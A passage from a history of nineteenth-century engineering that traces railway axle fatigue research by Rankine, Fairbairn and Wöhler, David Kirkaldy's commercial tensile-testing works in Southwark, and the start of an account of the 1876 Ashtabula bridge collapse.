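Railway axles were breaking without warning several years before the Dee Bridge fell. On 8 May 1842, a train was taking people back to Paris from celebrations at Versailles for King Louis-Philippe's saint's day when an axle of the leading locomotive snapped near Meudon. The carriages piled into the engine and the wreck caught fire. The passengers were locked in, as was the custom on French railways. Estimates of the deaths range from 52 to 200.

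The French gave up locking the doors, but the axles were a harder problem. If an axle breaks on its first trip, the iron was probably bad or the shaft too thin. But many axles broke after years of use, under loads they had carried every day, with no visible fault beforehand. Today engineers would suspect fatigue. The Open University's *Tay Bridge disaster* says the Versailles axle almost certainly failed this way, from a crack that grew at a sharp corner where the shaft changed thickness.

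*A History of Fatigue* (Schütz, 1996) begins with a mining official named Albert, who had already tested for this kind of failure. After conveyor chains failed in the mines at Clausthal in Germany, he built a machine to load chains repeatedly, and he published his results in 1837. He also invented the wire rope, which could replace the chains, but railways had no such substitute for axles.

### Fibres and crystals

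Good wrought iron has a fibrous texture, a little like wood, but many broken axles showed a bright, grainy face. Engineers in the 1840s usually concluded that years of vibration had slowly turned the fibres into crystals. They thought crystalline iron was weaker along its length, so an axle would snap under a shock it could have withstood when new. This explained why axles broke suddenly after years of use and why the broken surface looked grainy.

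William Rankine, a Scottish engineer in his early twenties, pointed out a gap in the evidence to the Institution of Civil Engineers in London on 7 March 1843. His paper, *On the causes of the unexpected breakage of the Journals of Railway Axles*, argued that crystals found at the break in an axle might have been there since the axle was forged. Nobody could examine the inside of the same piece of iron before and after its working life.

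He then described five axles from a large collection that had broken after two to four years of running. All five had broken at the corner where the journal (the narrow end that turns in the bearing) met the thicker body of the axle. A smooth, regular crack, on average half an inch deep, ran around the neck of each journal. It had apparently worked inwards from the surface until the sound iron left in the middle was too thin to stand the shocks. The iron was still fibrous in every specimen.

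The strength of a round bar in bending varies with the cube of its diameter. A crack half an inch deep all the way round a three-inch journal therefore leaves a two-inch core with only about 30 per cent of the original strength.

Rankine blamed the abrupt change in thickness, which he thought made shocks worse at that point. He also thought the fibres gave way there because the body of the axle suddenly stopped them from stretching. His remedy was to forge the journal with a large curve at the shoulder, so that the fibres ran continuously round it. To test the idea, several axles were made with one curved end and one ordinary end. The ordinary ends broke at the first hammer blow, and the curved ends took five to eight.

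The remedy was right, although hammering an axle poorly reproduces the effects of three years on the railway. Stress concentrates at a sharp corner, as it did in the model of the Dee girder, and a curve spreads it out. Rankine still thought vibration contributed to the damage, and so did his audience. One member, J. O. York, thought that fixing the wheels tightly to a solid axle checked its vibrations and made a fracture more likely, and he preferred hollow axles.

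The dispute had practical consequences. If vibration alters the whole bar, changing its shape will not prevent failure, and it is safest to scrap the bar after a certain distance. If a crack starts at a corner, a railway can round off the corner and inspect it for cracks. Both approaches seem to have been used on French mail coaches. Schütz cites an 1853 book in which one engineer's rule was to replace coach axles after 60,000 kilometres, and another's was to inspect them after 70,000 and weld up any cracks. The cracks appeared mainly where the axle's thickness changed.

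The word "fatigue" came into English in this sense in 1854, when Frederick Braithwaite read a paper on it to the Institution of Civil Engineers. He credited the term to Joshua Field, a consulting engineer, though Petroski notes that the Frenchman Jean-Victor Poncelet had written of fatigue in springs in 1839. Braithwaite's examples included a cast-iron girder that broke under a beer vat, which the brewery had repeatedly filled and emptied. A vat shakes a girder much less than a train does, so the break was hard to blame on vibration. Rankine joined the discussion and thought the paper confirmed his own ideas.

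According to Petroski, crystallisation remained the accepted explanation of brittle fractures for the rest of the century, even after David Kirkaldy showed in the 1860s that fibrous iron can look crystalline where it breaks suddenly.

### Fairbairn's girder

Engineers faced the same question on a larger scale with wrought-iron bridges. After the success of the Britannia and Conway bridges, railways ordered wrought-iron girders everywhere, and contractors bid for the work by weight. According to William Fairbairn, some of these girders were so badly proportioned that little more than double the permanent load would have broken them. The Board of Trade asked him to find out how long such a girder would last under traffic and paid for the experiments, which he reported in *Experiments to Determine the Effect of Impact, Vibratory Action, and Long-Continued Changes* (1864).

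Fairbairn already had evidence that a constant load did little harm over time. From 1837 to 1844 he had left weights hanging on cast-iron bars, some of them close to the breaking load. One bar broke after 37 days, possibly by accident, but most of the bars that survived the initial loading hardly moved in years. The load on a bridge, however, comes and goes. The royal commission of 1847 had bent iron bars repeatedly, but Fairbairn wanted to test a riveted girder of the kind railways were buying.

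His girder was 16 inches deep and rested on brick piers 20 feet apart. He made it of moderately good iron, to represent a bridge of doubtful strength, and calculated that 12 tons at the middle would break it. A long lever beneath the girder gripped its bottom flange and carried weights at the far end. A water-wheel drove a rod that raised that end of the lever to take the load off the girder, then lowered it to put the load back. A slot in the rod let the lever hang free for several seconds on each stroke, so the loaded girder trembled as a bridge does under a train. The machine repeated this seven or eight times a minute, night and day, and a counter recorded the number of cycles.

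Work began on 21 March 1860. These were the main stages:

| Load at the middle, in tons | Share of the breaking weight | Changes of load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.96 | one-quarter | 596,790 | No visible damage |
| 3.50 | two-sevenths | 403,210 | No visible damage |
| 4.68 | two-fifths | 5,175 | Broke near the middle |
| 2.96, after repair | one-quarter | 3,124,100 | No growing damage |
| 4.00 | one-third | 313,000 | Broke beside the repair |

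The girder showed no sign of damage during the first million changes of load. Its sag under a quarter of the breaking weight was still about 0.17 inches after two months. Fairbairn then raised the load to two-fifths of the breaking weight, and the girder tore apart within a few days. He riveted a patch over the break and started again. The girder broke again on 9 January 1862.

He estimated that a bridge undergoing a hundred changes of load a day would last about eight years if loaded to a third of its breaking weight, and 328 years if loaded to a quarter. The eight-year figure comes from the test, but the 328-year figure assumes that the girder could have withstood 12 million changes. It had withstood just over three million after the repair, equivalent to about 85 years of use.

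Engineers had been using the loads that broke the girder. At the Dee inquest, Henry Robertson had treated a third of the breaking load as the customary limit. Fairbairn believed Brunel had been willing to load wrought iron to a third or even two-fifths. The royal commission's limit of one-sixth now seemed much less overcautious than it had in 1849.

Fairbairn also converted his loads into stresses. The bottom flange had survived millions of changes of load at 4.62 tons per square inch and had broken at 6.25 and 7.31. He therefore thought the Board of Trade's limit of five tons was ample for iron in tension, though he had not been able to find out what evidence it was based on. He still thought it "not improbable" that vibration made iron crystalline.

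One weakness of the experiment, which he partly acknowledged, was that he had put every load on the same girder, one after another, so the final 313,000 changes of load fell on metal that had already been through three million. The earlier loads might have slowly caused damage that did not show in the girder's sag. To find out what each load does by itself, an experimenter needs many matching pieces and has to repeat one size of load on each piece until it breaks.

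### Wöhler measures an axle at work

In 1852 the Prussian minister of commerce appointed August Wöhler, the engineer in charge of rolling stock on a Prussian state railway, to a commission on broken axles and derailments, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Wöhler, August*. He later recalled that the railways had designed their axles never to fail, and were embarrassed when large numbers of them did. People blamed vibration, the earth's magnetism and other "dark notions" before they accepted that the axles "had failed because they were too weak".

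Wöhler first had to find out how much force a moving train puts on an axle. By 1858 he had built a gauge with levers that moved a scriber as the axle bent, scratching the amount of bending on a zinc plate. He fitted it to goods and passenger vehicles running to Berlin from Breslau and Frankfurt an der Oder, over 22,000 kilometres in all, and read off the largest bend on each trip. He then bent the axle in the workshop with a dynamometer fixed to the wheel rims, to find the force that produced a scratch of each size. The greatest bending force in service was 1.33 times the force on the axle at rest.

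He then estimated how often that force would act on an axle. He expected axles to run about 200,000 miles before their journals wore out. The worst bends came less than once a mile, so an axle would be safe if it could withstand 200,000 of them. He had no figures yet for how iron held up under that many bends, so he estimated those too, and arrived at an allowable load of about 6,800 kilograms per axle. Schütz regards this as the first design for a limited working life, and says the next known example came some 75 years later.

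The estimate needed testing. The engineer William Unwin described Wöhler's machines and reprinted his most important results in *Testing of Materials of Construction* (Unwin, 1888). In the best known and simplest machine, a belt turned a short axle in a wooden frame, and a test bar stuck out from each end like the journals of a real axle. A spring bent each bar by pulling steadily on its free end. As the bar turned, metal on the stretched side reached the squeezed side half a turn later, so each turn stretched and squeezed every fibre near the surface once, as each turn of a wheel does in a loaded axle.

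Wöhler built other machines that pulled, bent or twisted bars without rotating them. Springs in these machines set the highest and lowest stress, so he could also test metal under loads that never fell to zero, like those on carriage springs. The whole programme took twelve years. One bar made 132 million turns, which would take more than four years of continuous running at one turn a second.

### From one load to millions

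These are some of Wöhler's results for axle iron made by the Phoenix company. Two samples pulled apart in the ordinary way broke at 21.1 and 21.5 tons per square inch. The last column converts his counts into distances for an axle with wheels three feet across, which turn about 560 times in a mile.

| Stress in each direction, in tons per square inch | Turns before breaking | Distance in miles |
|---|---|---|
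| 15.3 | 56,430 | 100 |
| 13.4 | 183,145 | 330 |
| 11.5 | 909,840 | 1,600 |
| 10.5 | 3,632,588 | 6,500 |
| 8.6 | 19,186,791 | 34,000 |
| 7.6 | Unbroken after 132,250,000 | 236,000 |

Suppose a railway buys an axle of this iron, and the fully loaded wagon puts a bending stress of 10.5 tons on it. The buyer pulls a sample apart and finds that it bears 21 tons, so the axle has a factor of safety of two. He then leaves the loaded wagon standing overnight, and in the morning the axle is still sound. The axle has passed both tests, but if it runs 50 miles a day at that stress, it will break in a little over four months, even if the iron has no flaw and the wagon is never overloaded.

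These conditions are harsher than those Wöhler had measured on the railway, where an axle reached its greatest stress only occasionally. For his original target of 200,000 bends, this iron could bear a stress of about 13 tons. An axle under the same stress at every turn could bear little more than half that.

The figures follow a fairly regular curve. In 1910 the American engineer Basquin, working largely from Wöhler's tables, described such curves with a power law. For the Phoenix iron, a version that fits is

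stress = 46 ÷ N^(1/10)

where N is the number of turns to failure and the stress is in tons per square inch. At 12.4 tons it gives about 490,000 turns, and Wöhler's bar broke after 479,490. Turned round, the formula makes the life of the bar fall with the tenth power of the stress. Cutting the stress by a tenth nearly triples the life, and a small mistake about the load can use up most of it.

The formula fails at the bottom of the table, where it predicts a break after about 66 million turns at 7.6 tons. The bar had made twice as many without breaking when the test ended. Wöhler concluded that iron would last practically for ever below a certain stress. He put the limit for wrought iron at 7.65 tons in each direction, a little over a third of its tensile strength.

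The limit depends on how the stress varies. If a load only pulls, and comes off completely each time, Wöhler's limit for wrought iron rises to 15.8 tons. If the stress never drops below 11.5 tons, the limit can reach 21. Schütz took Wöhler to mean that the range between the highest and lowest stress matters most, but that a higher maximum reduces the range the metal can stand. This fits the figures better than Unwin's reading, that only the range matters. The range is almost the same in the earlier case and when the load comes off completely, at 15.3 and 15.8 tons, but it falls to 9.5 when the stress stays at 11.5 or above.

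A bridge girder is normally loaded and unloaded in one direction, and Wöhler's limit for that kind of loading was 15.8 tons. Fairbairn's girder had broken at 6.25 tons. The vibration, the patch and the girder's earlier history may explain part of the gap, but the shape of the metal probably explains more. Wöhler tested smooth bars with rounded shoulders, while Fairbairn's flange was full of rivet holes that he did not deduct in his calculation.

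Wöhler had measured how the shape of a bar's shoulders affected the number of pulls it could survive. Under about 17 tons, an iron bar with rounded shoulders lasted 480,852 pulls, and one with square shoulders lasted 37,828. The contrast was greater in steel. At 22 tons, a rounded bar was still whole after 13 million pulls, while a square-shouldered one broke after 35,486. These results supported Rankine's curved shoulder and showed a far larger effect than he had found in his hammer tests.

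Wöhler proposed that designers use a factor of safety of two against a single load and another of two against repeated loads. For a smooth iron bar under an on-and-off pull, this would allow 7.9 tons, enough to have broken Fairbairn's girder. But Wöhler said that his factors applied only to plain sections, and that riveted joints and unusual shapes needed tests of their own.

### Who used the results

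Prussian railwaymen had the results first. In 1870, the year of his final report, Wöhler compared his test figures with the stresses in axles that met the technical regulations of the German railways, and judged those axles completely safe. The regulations set the load according to the axle's material and diameter, and also covered the curve between axle and journal. After Wöhler left the railway, the Prussian government continued the experiments in Berlin, where his successor Spangenberg confirmed the results, which Wöhler had published only as tables, and drew them as curves.

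Foreign engineers heard of Wöhler early. The London journal *Engineering* predicted in 1867 that people would remember his work long after they had forgotten the prize-winning exhibits at that year's Paris exhibition. But in 1888 Unwin still knew of only one reasonably complete account of it in English, in the same journal. American engineers could find Wöhler's law in a translation of Weyrauch's German textbook, which *On An Apparatus for Testing The Resistance of Metals to Repeated Shocks* (1880) quotes.

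Designers could also use the results without reading about the experiments. Molesworth's pocketbook came to include a rule that agreed with Wöhler's and Spangenberg's tests. For wrought iron that is always pulled in the same direction, the stress that would break it after endless repetition is

13.94 + 6.90 × (least stress ÷ greatest stress)

in tons per square inch. If a bridge's own weight supplies half the greatest stress in a tie bar, this comes to 17.4 tons. For a part that is pulled and pushed equally, like an axle, the companion formula gives 7.43. The designer then applied a factor of safety. Like the bars it came from, the rule took no account of rivet holes.

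Other engineers did not believe that iron could break at a third of its measured strength. Some called the bending tests worthless because Wöhler had calculated the stress in his bars by a formula that holds only up to the elastic limit. Above that limit, the outer fibres yield and the true stress is lower than the formula gives. Unwin answered that correcting the error would strengthen the finding, since the bars had broken at even smaller stresses than Wöhler recorded. The error was also small at the low stresses that mattered most, and the machine that pulled bars instead of bending them gave the same pattern.

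Wöhler also offered no mechanism to replace crystallisation, so an engineer could accept every number in his tables and still believe that explanation. Smith and Hillmansen (2004), in *A brief historical overview of the fatigue of railway axles*, call the understanding gained from this early research "phenomenological", meaning it described how metal behaved without explaining why.

Bridge designers needed the tables less than axle makers did. A designer who kept to the Board of Trade's limit of five tons per square inch kept stresses below those that had broken Fairbairn's girder, whether or not he believed that repeated loading made iron crystalline. A cautious limit for a single load also gave some protection against repeated loads, as long as the joints were good and the trains did not get much heavier.

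The Open University takes a harsher view. It infers from the many later accidents probably due to fatigue that practising engineers apparently did not read Rankine, Fairbairn or Wöhler. The accidents alone cannot prove this, because a locomotive superintendent who had read all three still had thousands of old axles in service and no easy way to see a crack hidden under a wheel or inside a bearing. The accidents continued, and in June 1870 an axle broke on a goods train near Newark in the English Midlands. An excursion train ran into the wreckage, killing 18 passengers. On Christmas Eve 1874 a wrought-iron tyre broke on a carriage at Shipton-on-Cherwell, near Oxford, and 34 people died. Colonel William Yolland, who investigated for the Board of Trade, pointed out that tyres broke from their bolt and rivet holes.

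## Independent tensile testing and the reading of fractures, 1858 to 1879

Fairbairn and Wöhler wanted to know how long iron lasts under repeated loads. An engineer receiving a delivery of iron plates only needed to know whether they were any good. Until the 1860s he usually judged them by eye or by how the metal worked under a hammer, according to an obituary in *David Kirkaldy (1820-1897)* on Grace's Guide. If he was buying a chain cable, he might put a proof load on it. He seldom broke a sample, because testing machines were slow and cumbersome. Instead he used a larger factor of safety to allow for bad metal, which meant paying for more iron.

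David Kirkaldy, the subject of the obituary, turned the tensile test into a service that any engineer could buy.

### Napier's new boilers

Kirkaldy joined Robert Napier's shipbuilding and engineering firm in Glasgow in 1843 and became its chief draughtsman. For more than ten years he spent his evenings recording how Napier's ships and engines performed, until resentful colleagues persuaded Napier to stop the measurements on trial trips.

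In 1858 Napier's firm received orders for high-pressure boilers and marine machinery that had to be light as well as strong. It proposed to make the boilers from "homogeneous metal", a mild steel melted in crucibles, and the machinery from puddled steel, which was made in the same kind of furnace as wrought iron. Both materials were new, and the firm asked Kirkaldy to compare them with the iron it normally used.

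Steam pressure stretches the shell of a boiler, so a metal twice as strong can hold the same pressure at half the thickness. Wöhler's axle iron broke at about 21 tons per square inch, and Kirkaldy found that homogeneous metal, a kind of steel, broke at about 40. But a thinner boiler would be safe only if the steel was reliably that strong and did not crack where iron would have stretched.

Kirkaldy designed a testing machine and began work on 13 April 1858. Napier's firm had expected a few experiments on each metal, but Kirkaldy got permission to extend them and did not finish until 18 September 1861. He also tested plates for the armoured warships *Black Prince* and *Hector*. He published his results as a book in 1862.

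Shipbuilders had tested plates before. Fairbairn began experiments on ship plates and riveted joints in 1838 and reported them in *An Experimental Inquiry into the Strength of Wrought-Iron Plates* (1850). In *David Kirkaldy (1820–1897) and his museum of destruction* (2013), the historian Frances Robertson writes that Fairbairn was looking for the general properties of materials, while Kirkaldy compared particular products and treated each specimen as a separate case.

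### Strength and contraction

Kirkaldy recorded two measures of ductility along with the breaking stress. Elongation is how much longer the bar has become by the time it breaks. Contraction of area is how much its cross-section has shrunk at the break. A ductile bar narrows to a neck before it parts, and a brittle one hardly narrows at all. These are some of his results for steel bars, as the handbook page *Tensile Strength And Ductility Of Steel Bars* reprints them:

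| Steel | Breaking stress, in tons per square inch | Elongation, per cent | Contraction of area, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turton's cast steel for tools | 59.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Jowitt's double shear steel | 53.0 | 13.5 | 19.6 |
| Krupp's cast steel for bolts | 41.8 | 15.3 | 34.0 |
| Shortridge's homogeneous metal | 40.5 | 13.7 | 36.6 |
| Mersey Company's puddled steel | 31.9 | 19.1 | 35.3 |
| Blochairn puddled steel, rolled | 31.3 | 11.3 | 19.4 |

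The strongest steel in the full list was twice as strong as the weakest, though much of that difference was because the steels were made for different uses. A cutting tool has to be hard, but nobody would have built a boiler from Turton's steel, which broke with almost no warning.

The Mersey and Blochairn steels in the last two rows had the same name and nearly the same strength, but the Mersey bar stretched much further before it broke and contracted nearly twice as much. A buyer who looked only at the breaking load would have thought them interchangeable.

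Kirkaldy later put this into a scale of quality for the India Office, the government department responsible for British India. Fidler's *Tests For Wrought Iron General Remarks Part 2* gives the figures. A round bar in class C, about the standard of the best Yorkshire iron, had to bear 27 tons per square inch and contract by 45 per cent. Class G, which the iron trade called "Best" (a better grade was "Best Best"), required only 23 tons and 20 per cent. Between the two classes the required strength falls by about 15 per cent and the required contraction by more than half, so contraction separated good iron from ordinary iron much more clearly than strength did.

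The direction of the sample mattered too, because rolling draws wrought iron out into fibres and a plate is weaker when pulled across them. A class G plate had to contract by 8 per cent when pulled along the fibres but only 3 per cent across them. In one of Kirkaldy's series of tests on steel plates, the strength was almost the same in both directions.

Workshops could use some of his findings immediately. Steel rivets were about a quarter weaker in shear than in tension, which designers of riveted joints needed to know. Hardening steel in water weakened it, but heating it and plunging it into oil made it tougher and much stronger. He took out a provisional patent on the oil process.

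### Fibrous and crystalline fractures

Kirkaldy also examined the broken ends. Fidler, in *Appearance Of The Fractured Surface Of Wrought Iron*, quotes six conclusions from the 1862 book. The first is that wrought iron always looks crystalline if it breaks suddenly and fibrous if it breaks gradually. The quality of the iron determines whether the crystals or fibres are fine or coarse. The six conclusions complicate the view, held by many engineers, that a fibrous fracture meant tough iron and a crystalline one meant bad, brittle iron.

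A single bar could show both fibrous and crystalline textures. If it contained roughly equal amounts of harder and softer iron, one part might stretch to its limit and tear, leaving fibres. The other part would then bear the whole load and snap, leaving crystals. For example, if a bar with a cross-section of two square inches carried 40 tons, the load on the second square inch would jump from 20 tons to 40 when the first gave way.

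Kirkaldy found that he could make broken pieces of the same bar look completely different by changing their shape, their treatment or the way he loaded them. In the argument about old axles, Rankine's difficulty had been that nobody could see inside the same iron before and after its working life. Kirkaldy avoided this problem by comparing pieces of one bar that differed only in how he prepared and broke them. If a sudden break was enough to produce a crystalline surface, such a surface on an old axle was no evidence that years of vibration had changed the iron.

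It also suggests why fatigue failures misled people. The last part of a cracked axle breaks suddenly, so it tends to look crystalline even if the iron is as fibrous as when it was forged.

Kirkaldy had not shown that vibration never alters iron, only that the usual evidence for it was worthless.

The word "always" in Kirkaldy's first conclusion was too strong. Fidler describes a test for the bolts that held armour plates on forts, in which a one-ton weight fell 30 feet and jerked the bolt lengthwise. Six or seven blows would pull a three-inch bolt apart, and the fracture had to be "silky fibrous, not crystalline in any degree". No bolt could have passed if blows always produced crystalline fractures. Kirkaldy allows in his sixth conclusion that some irons look much the same however they are broken.

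If an investigator found a fibrous surface on a broken tie bar, the iron was probably decent and had had time to stretch, since Fidler says that bad iron is never fibrous. A crystalline surface could mean either bad iron or good iron that had broken suddenly. To find out which, the investigator had to cut another piece from the same bar and pull it apart slowly. Later British specifications required wrought iron to show both kinds of surface. The inspector nicked a test piece on one side and bent it back, which had to expose fibres, then nicked it all round and broke it off short, which had to expose fine, even crystals.

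The word "fractography" dates only from the 1940s. By then metallurgists had long been examining polished, acid-etched metal under microscopes, a technique that the Engineering Hall of Fame's *David Kirkaldy* credits Kirkaldy with pioneering. But polishing destroys the fracture surface, and an ordinary microscope can focus on only a thin slice of a rough surface at a time. Electron microscopes largely solved the focusing problem. They show flat facets where crystals have split, tiny cups where ductile metal has torn, and, in many fatigue cracks, fine ridges left by successive loads.

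Clausing (1966) later pulled bars of a single mild steel, some with a notch cut round them, at room temperature and at lower temperatures down to that of liquid nitrogen. The average strain at fracture ranged from 0.02 to 0.87. Cold or a notch can make a ductile steel break in a brittle way even under a slow pull, so a crystalline surface does not prove a sudden blow.

### The machine in Southwark

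Kirkaldy left Napier's in 1861 and spent two and a half years designing a larger machine. He patented it in 1863 and paid for it himself. Greenwood and Batley of Leeds started building it in June 1864 but took so long that he had it sent to London unfinished, according to *Facts not Opinions*, the website of Kirkaldy's Testing Works, the museum that now owns the machine. He opened for business off Southwark Street on 1 January 1866.

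The machine is 47 feet 7 inches long, weighs about 116 tons and lies on its side. A steam engine originally supplied pressurised water to a cylinder, and the water pushed a ram that pulled on one end of the specimen. The other end pulled on a system of levers, which balanced the force against much smaller weights, on the same principle as Gauthey's stone-crusher of 1770. Weighing the load separately avoids the common error of estimating the pull from the water pressure, which is inaccurate because friction in the ram uses up an unknown amount of that pressure.

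The machine could pull with 440 tons, enough to break a wrought-iron bar with a cross-section of about 20 square inches. The bottom flange of a Dee girder, with a cross-section of roughly 60 square inches and a strength of 6.5 tons per square inch, would have broken at about 390 tons. Kirkaldy could therefore test whole bridge links, columns and riveted joints as well as small bars cut from them. Robertson says Kirkaldy refused to work with small, refined laboratory samples because the materials builders used were not uniform.

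### From sample to certificate

Suppose a client sends in a round bar of wrought iron. A workman turns it on a lathe to a diameter of 1.13 inches, which gives a cross-section of one square inch, and makes two marks on it ten inches apart. The bar then goes into the testing machine.

At first the bar stretches by about a hundredth of an inch, and would spring back if the operator removed the load. At around 13 tons it suddenly stretches much more, and from then on most of the stretch is permanent. The load continues to rise to a maximum of 22 tons. One part of the bar then begins to narrow, the load falls to about 19 tons, and the bar breaks at this neck.

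The operator fits the two halves together and finds the marks 12.6 inches apart, an elongation of 26 per cent. The diameter at the break is 0.82 inches, so the area has shrunk to 0.53 square inches, a contraction of 47 per cent. He enters these figures with a breaking stress of 22 tons and notes that the fracture is fibrous.

The 22 tons is partly a convention. Unwin pointed out that the usual figure for breaking stress is the highest load divided by the bar's original area, although the bar breaks at a lower load, after its cross-section has shrunk. When this bar breaks, it carries 19 tons on 0.53 square inches, or about 36 tons per square inch. The convention does no harm as long as everyone follows it.

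Elongation is trickier because it depends on the distance between the operator's marks. The inch of metal around the break may stretch by more than half an inch, while the other inches stretch by about a fifth of an inch each. If the operator had put his marks two inches apart across the break, he would have reported about 40 per cent for the same iron. The sample's shape also matters. Thick metal on both sides of a short neck stops the neck from thinning freely, so a grooved bar can seem stronger and less ductile than a plain one. Kirkaldy's study of these effects of shape led to a better bolt for armour plates. Because of the same effects, buyers could not safely compare results from two testers who used samples of different shapes.

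Kirkaldy sometimes cut a regular pattern of circles and diagonal lines into a steel plate before pulling it. The distorted pattern showed where the metal had stretched. He kept broken specimens in what he called his museum of fractures, where clients could inspect them. The 14 volumes of the Science Museum Group's *Records of David Kirkaldy & Son* list his customers' names and results. The museum in Southwark displays an 1877 certificate for tests on bricks for a Midland Railway line.

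### Who paid for independence

Kirkaldy got work at once from Britain and abroad. Krupp, the steelmaker in Essen, Prussia, was one of his first clients and kept sending samples for a long time. Joseph Cubitt hired him in 1866 to test materials for Blackfriars Bridge in London, and in 1869 Kirkaldy tested materials for the steel bridge that James Eads was building across the Mississippi at St Louis. He also certified mooring chains for the London docks. By the start of 1874 he had moved his testing machine to a larger building he had built at 99 Southwark Street, with the motto "Facts not Opinions" over the door.

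Kirkaldy did not make iron or build bridges, so he had no product to protect. But he lived on fees from the people whose disputes he settled, as one of his obituaries points out. No law obliged anyone to use him, and a client who disliked a result could take his next samples elsewhere. He stayed honest mainly because of his character and because buyers would have put little trust in his certificates if they thought he could be persuaded to change a result. The obituary says he often lost money by refusing to compromise.

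Kirkaldy also made enemies, and *The Engineer* thought he had probably been "the best hated man in London" at one time. When he compared plates from Essen with plates from six Yorkshire works and ranked them by strength, angry ironmasters threatened to sue. Robertson dates this to 1862, but Science Museum Group's *Kirkaldy's Experimental Inquiry into the properties of Essen and Yorkshire Wrought-Iron Plates* dates the published results to 1876. By then Krupp of Essen had been a client for years. There is no sign that this affected the figures, but a manufacturer whose plates ranked lower would be quick to mention it.

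Private testing also limited what other engineers could learn. Unwin doubted that anyone but a public institution could publish full methods and results. Kirkaldy had always meant to publish a summary of his tests, but it did not appear until 1891, when his son published a book with data from about 12,000 experiments.

### What a certificate left out

A test certificate described only the piece of metal tested, so a manufacturer who chose the piece could send his best. Fidler recommended that the buyer take pieces at random from each delivery and break them. He admitted that some bad iron would get through, but the buyer would learn the average quality and how much it varied.

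For Hammersmith Bridge, which opened in 1887, Kirkaldy's works tested two samples from every batch of 50 suspension links. If five links in a batch were bad, the chance of missing all of them with two random samples was

45/50 × 44/49 = 0.81

or about four in five. If the whole batch came from poor steel, either sample would show it. This kind of testing is therefore good at catching a bad supplier or a bad day at the furnace, and poor at catching a single flawed link.

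An alternative was to put a light proof load on every piece and reject any that stretched too much. A proof load does not show the breaking strength, and Fidler warns that a load past the elastic limit damages good iron.

Iron with a good certificate could also fail from fatigue, or because the design was weak, as with the Dee girders. Kirkaldy tested some complete joints and used parts, including worn steel rails. He also showed, against strong opposition, that punching rivet holes in steel damaged it and that drilling was safer. But these were experiments on particular designs, and a client who wanted only a certificate for his iron did not have to pay for them.

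Unwin also worried about pass marks. If one steel bears 30 tons and stretches 25 per cent, and another bears 28 tons and stretches 30 per cent, an engineer cannot tell from those figures which is better for a bridge, where neither will come near such loads. Buyers needed to decide quickly, so they set more or less arbitrary limits. Unwin wrote that some widely used tests had discouraged manufacturers from making the best material. Brunel had predicted much the same effect from government rules, but these tests were set in private contracts.

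### Why testing grew

Kirkaldy made his first tests for a shipyard that wanted lighter boilers, almost eleven years after the Dee bridge collapsed. He opened in London nearly fourteen years before the Tay Bridge fell. The museum in Southwark presents the two collapses as proof that engineers needed thorough testing, but the dates do not support them as the reason Kirkaldy started.

New materials are a better explanation. Engineers had decades of experience with wrought iron and could judge it fairly well by eye and hammer, but this helped them little with steel. In 1888, Unwin wrote that new materials had forced engineers to use testing machines more. Something similar had happened earlier in the century, when the Admiralty replaced hemp anchor cables with iron chains. According to Imperial College London, that change led to the first large testing machine, which could pull with a force of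 100 tons.

The people who paid for tests had a commercial use for the results. For foreign steelmakers such as Krupp and the Swedish firm Fagersta, a London certificate could win over British buyers who did not know their products. The established Yorkshire makers could already charge higher prices because of their reputation, and had more to lose from a ranking. Government departments and bridge engineers wanted evidence they could use to reject a bad delivery.

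Accidents probably added to this demand, although it is hard to say how much. Robertson quotes Knut Styffe, head of the Technological Institute in Stockholm, who told his students in 1869 that travellers' lives were "at the mercy of iron and steel". An engineer who believed that would be more willing to pay for a test. The disasters also brought Kirkaldy some work directly. The Open University's *Mechanical tests by David Kirkaldy* describes how the engineer Henry Law hired him in 1880 to break pieces salvaged from the Tay Bridge.

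## Ashtabula and the Tay Bridge, 1876 to 1881

Kirkaldy's clients paid him to break samples of metal. The owners or a government inspector usually tested a finished railway bridge more gently, by driving heavy locomotives onto it and checking how far it sagged. A bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, and another over the Tay in Scotland passed such tests. The Ashtabula bridge fell under a passenger train after eleven years, and the Tay Bridge after nineteen months.

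### Amasa Stone's iron truss

A truss is a girder made of separate bars. Two chords, one above the other, run the length of the span, and upright and sloping bars connect them. In the type that William Howe patented, the load squeezes the sloping bars, called braces, and pulls on the uprights. Howe used timber for the chords and braces and wrought-iron rods for the uprights.

Amasa Stone, Howe's brother-in-law, had bought rights to the patent and built many of these bridges in wood. By 1863 he was president of the railroad through Ashtabula, and he decided to replace the wooden bridge there with an all-iron Howe truss. He had built only one before, and it was 30 feet long. The new bridge spanned just over 150 feet, with the track on top, about 70 feet above the creek.

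The top chord and the braces were made of wrought-iron I-beams lying side by side. At the joints, the chord beams pushed against lugs, short projections on cast-iron blocks. Joseph Tomlinson, who drew the plans, told Stone that the braces were too weak, and Stone dismissed him. Griggs, in *Ashtabula Bridge Failure*, quotes the railroad's chief engineer, Charles Collins, who thought the bridge was "rather an experiment".

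When workmen first removed the temporary supports, the span sank 2½ inches below level. They jacked it up and filled the gaps at the joints with thin packing plates. When they removed the supports again, several braces buckled under the bridge's own weight. Stone added more beams and had workmen give the braces a quarter turn so that the flanges lay horizontal, cutting away parts of the beams to make them fit. Peet's *The Ashtabula Disaster* reports that the foreman, A. L. Rogers, testified that Stone had checked how he tightened the upright rods and called the work well done.

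The railroad then tested the bridge with three locomotives, each weighing 30 to 40 tons. They crossed at speed and then stood on the span, which sagged very little and sprang back. Trains used it for the next eleven years, although drivers began to report snapping sounds as they crossed.

On the evening of 29 December 1876, the Pacific Express, with two locomotives and eleven cars, came onto the bridge in a snowstorm at 10 to 15 miles an hour. The driver of the first engine heard a crack and felt the bridge sinking. He opened the throttle and reached solid ground, as the driver at the Dee had done. The rest of the train went down with the bridge, and stoves and lamps set the wooden cars on fire. The official count was 92 dead, but nobody knew exactly how many people had been on board.

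### Weak braces and a hole in a casting

A coroner's jury sat for 68 days and held the railroad company responsible. The Ohio legislature set up its own committee, whose three engineers calculated the factor of safety of each part. They found the bars in tension very strong and those in compression very weak.

Stone had used more than enough iron but had arranged it badly. Each brace was a bundle of thin I-beams that nobody had fastened together, so the danger was sideways buckling, as in the top flange at the Dee. An I-beam resists bending about five times better in one direction than in the other. The engineers worked out that a few plates, 3½ inches wide and half an inch thick, riveted in a zigzag across each bundle, would have stopped the beams from bending in their weak direction and made the braces five times as strong. In the top chord, the plates would also have shortened the length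 over which a beam could bow, which the engineers reckoned would have doubled its strength again, to ten times the original.

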